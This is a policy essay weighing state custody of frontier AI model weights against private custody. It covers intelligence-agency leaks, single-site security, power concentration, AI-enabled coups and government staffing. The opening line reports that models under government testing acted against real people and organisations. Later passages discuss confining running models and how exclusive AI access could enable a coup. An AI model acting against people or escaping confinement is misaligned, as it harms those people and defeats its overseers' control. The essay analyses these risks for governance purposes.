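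State custody has no obvious advantage in confining a running model. Models being tested by AISI, a government body, still acted against real people and organisations. Confinement depends on people who understand how a particular model behaves, and most of them work for the developer. A classified site would also keep out many of the independent researchers who might notice something the operator missed.

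### The state's own leaks

Some of the worst known losses of digital secrets happened at intelligence agencies, which had all the advantages listed in the table. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA). In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. Within a month somebody had built EternalBlue into WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in a more destructive attack that June.

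The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft once it knew its hacking tools had been stolen, and Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, two months before WannaCry. Many victims hadn't installed it. No patch could make stolen model weights useless, since they don't depend on a flaw in someone else's product. The public still doesn't know how the Shadow Brokers got the NSA's tools.

The CIA lost a large part of its own collection of hacking tools in 2016 and found out when WikiLeaks published them a year later. An internal review concluded that users had shared administrators' passwords and that the agency couldn't tell exactly how much it had lost. The reviewers wrote that the agency might never have known about the theft if the thief had quietly given the material to another state. A custodian of model weights should expect this kind of theft, which may never be discovered, because a foreign government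 has no reason to publish a model it has stolen.

The records a state collects to vet people can themselves be stolen. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken the records of 21.5 million people from its personnel office, including the SF-86 forms of people who had applied for security clearances. Those forms would be very useful to a foreign agency looking for a custodian with debts or relatives abroad.

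These cases count against any plan that assumes moving the weights to a government site is enough to secure them. They don't show that agencies lose secrets more often than companies, because agencies have more enemies and more secrets, and nobody knows how many thefts from either have gone unnoticed.

### One large target

State custody would probably gather models in fewer places. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that if these places also do nuclear work, an intruder who wants a model only for commercial reasons could look like a spy mapping weapons systems, and officials might respond as if the nuclear arsenal were under threat. The national laboratories are also becoming more connected. The head of the agency that runs the nuclear weapons programme describes an "interconnected web of supercomputers" in War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father's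 Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*.

Keeping models at a single national site doesn't always make theft more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers with similar models each have a 10% chance of losing their weights in a given year, and that the thefts are independent. The chance that at least one model is stolen is then 41%. A national site with a 20% chance of theft would be twice as likely to lose its weights as any one developer, but would still roughly halve the overall chance of a theft. If one stolen frontier model would do most of the damage that several would, a single well-guarded site is better even when it attracts more attackers. But losing the national site's model would be far worse if it were far more capable than any the five developers would have built.

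### Who controls the controller

The stronger objection to state custody is that a government's leaders have few rivals left to check them if they control the only copy of the most capable model as well as the police and the army.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. She finds the nuclear analogy useful because it draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals. Private custody already gives a few chief executives that kind of responsibility. Moving the models to the state would transfer it to officials, but would not necessarily divide it among more people. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to approve a launch, and a state or private custodian could adopt a similar rule for its most dangerous models.

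Events in June 2026 gave a small preview of government control over access. At the White House's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to customers whom the government had approved individually. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) reports that companies weren't sure which agency was in charge, since the request to OpenAI came from the White House and the order to Anthropic came from the Commerce Department. Brad Carson, who runs a political group that favours AI safety rules, thought the government was right to be able to recall dangerous models but called its approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". The government did not have custody of either model, so it had to act through the companies, whereas with custody it could have limited access itself.

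*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a paper by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought, considers the most centralised option. This is to merge the leading Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A merger would end the race among American companies, but it might alarm China into racing harder. A single project would be easier to defend in some ways, but it might also provoke more serious attempts at theft, and the government could instead help several projects improve their security. Hadshar and Davidson are more definite that a merger would concentrate power, because a single project would have no competitors to expose its abuses or offer its customers an alternative.

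They leaned against centralising for that reason, but stressed their uncertainty and thought it more useful to improve whichever arrangement comes about. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson and two colleagues, later described how power might be abused. Leaders who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Advanced AI could do much of the work of those soldiers and officials. A small group with exclusive access to the best models would then need fewer people's consent.

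Belfield proposes a partnership intended to keep the security of a single site while sharing control. The United States, its allies and AI companies would jointly train frontier models at facilities with extensive security. They would start with a pilot project, increase funding gradually if it worked, and later bring in the remaining private projects. Access to scarce advanced chips would give companies and governments a reason to join. He thinks such a project could be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single state.

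Several governments could watch one another, which answers part of Forethought's objection. But each partner would bring its own staff, and a foreign agency would need to recruit only one of these people. The plan also assumes that progress will keep depending on enormous amounts of computing power. Belfield acknowledges that the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, let outsiders build comparable models cheaply.

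### Who would do the work

A state custodian needs people who understand both AI systems and the defence of secret networks, and such people are rare everywhere. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, called the lack of talent "the government's most conspicuous AI deficit". Congress's auditors found in December 2023 that the Defense Department hadn't defined its AI workforce, so it couldn't reliably say how many AI workers it had or needed. America's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, lost about a third of its staff in 2025, according to press reports.

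No public count of AI security specialists seems to exist, but the pay gap between government and private developers makes a shortage in government very likely. The main US federal pay scale was capped at $195,200 in 2025, while leading AI developers offer experienced engineers several times that, including shares. New government recruits may also wait many months for a security clearance.

Outside experts have also questioned the government's technical judgement. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, read an analysis of Amazon's research on Claude Fable 5 and saw no risk beyond those of other public models. He said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the order against Fable had a factual basis, according to WPXI's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Officials may have known something he didn't, so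 the episode isn't conclusive evidence of how good the government's experts are.

Governments can recruit well when they make an effort. AISI hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind within about a year of its founding, partly by paying above the usual civil-service rates. The American national laboratories avoid the federal pay scale because their employees work for contractors. Even so, Aric Hagberg, who leads a computing division at Los Alamos, told Vox that on AI "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here", though the laboratory has been at the front of computing since the 1940s.

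Hiring a contractor does not end an agency's shortage of experts. The agency still needs enough experts on staff to judge the contractor's work and to overrule the contractor when, for example, a camera has been broken for six months.
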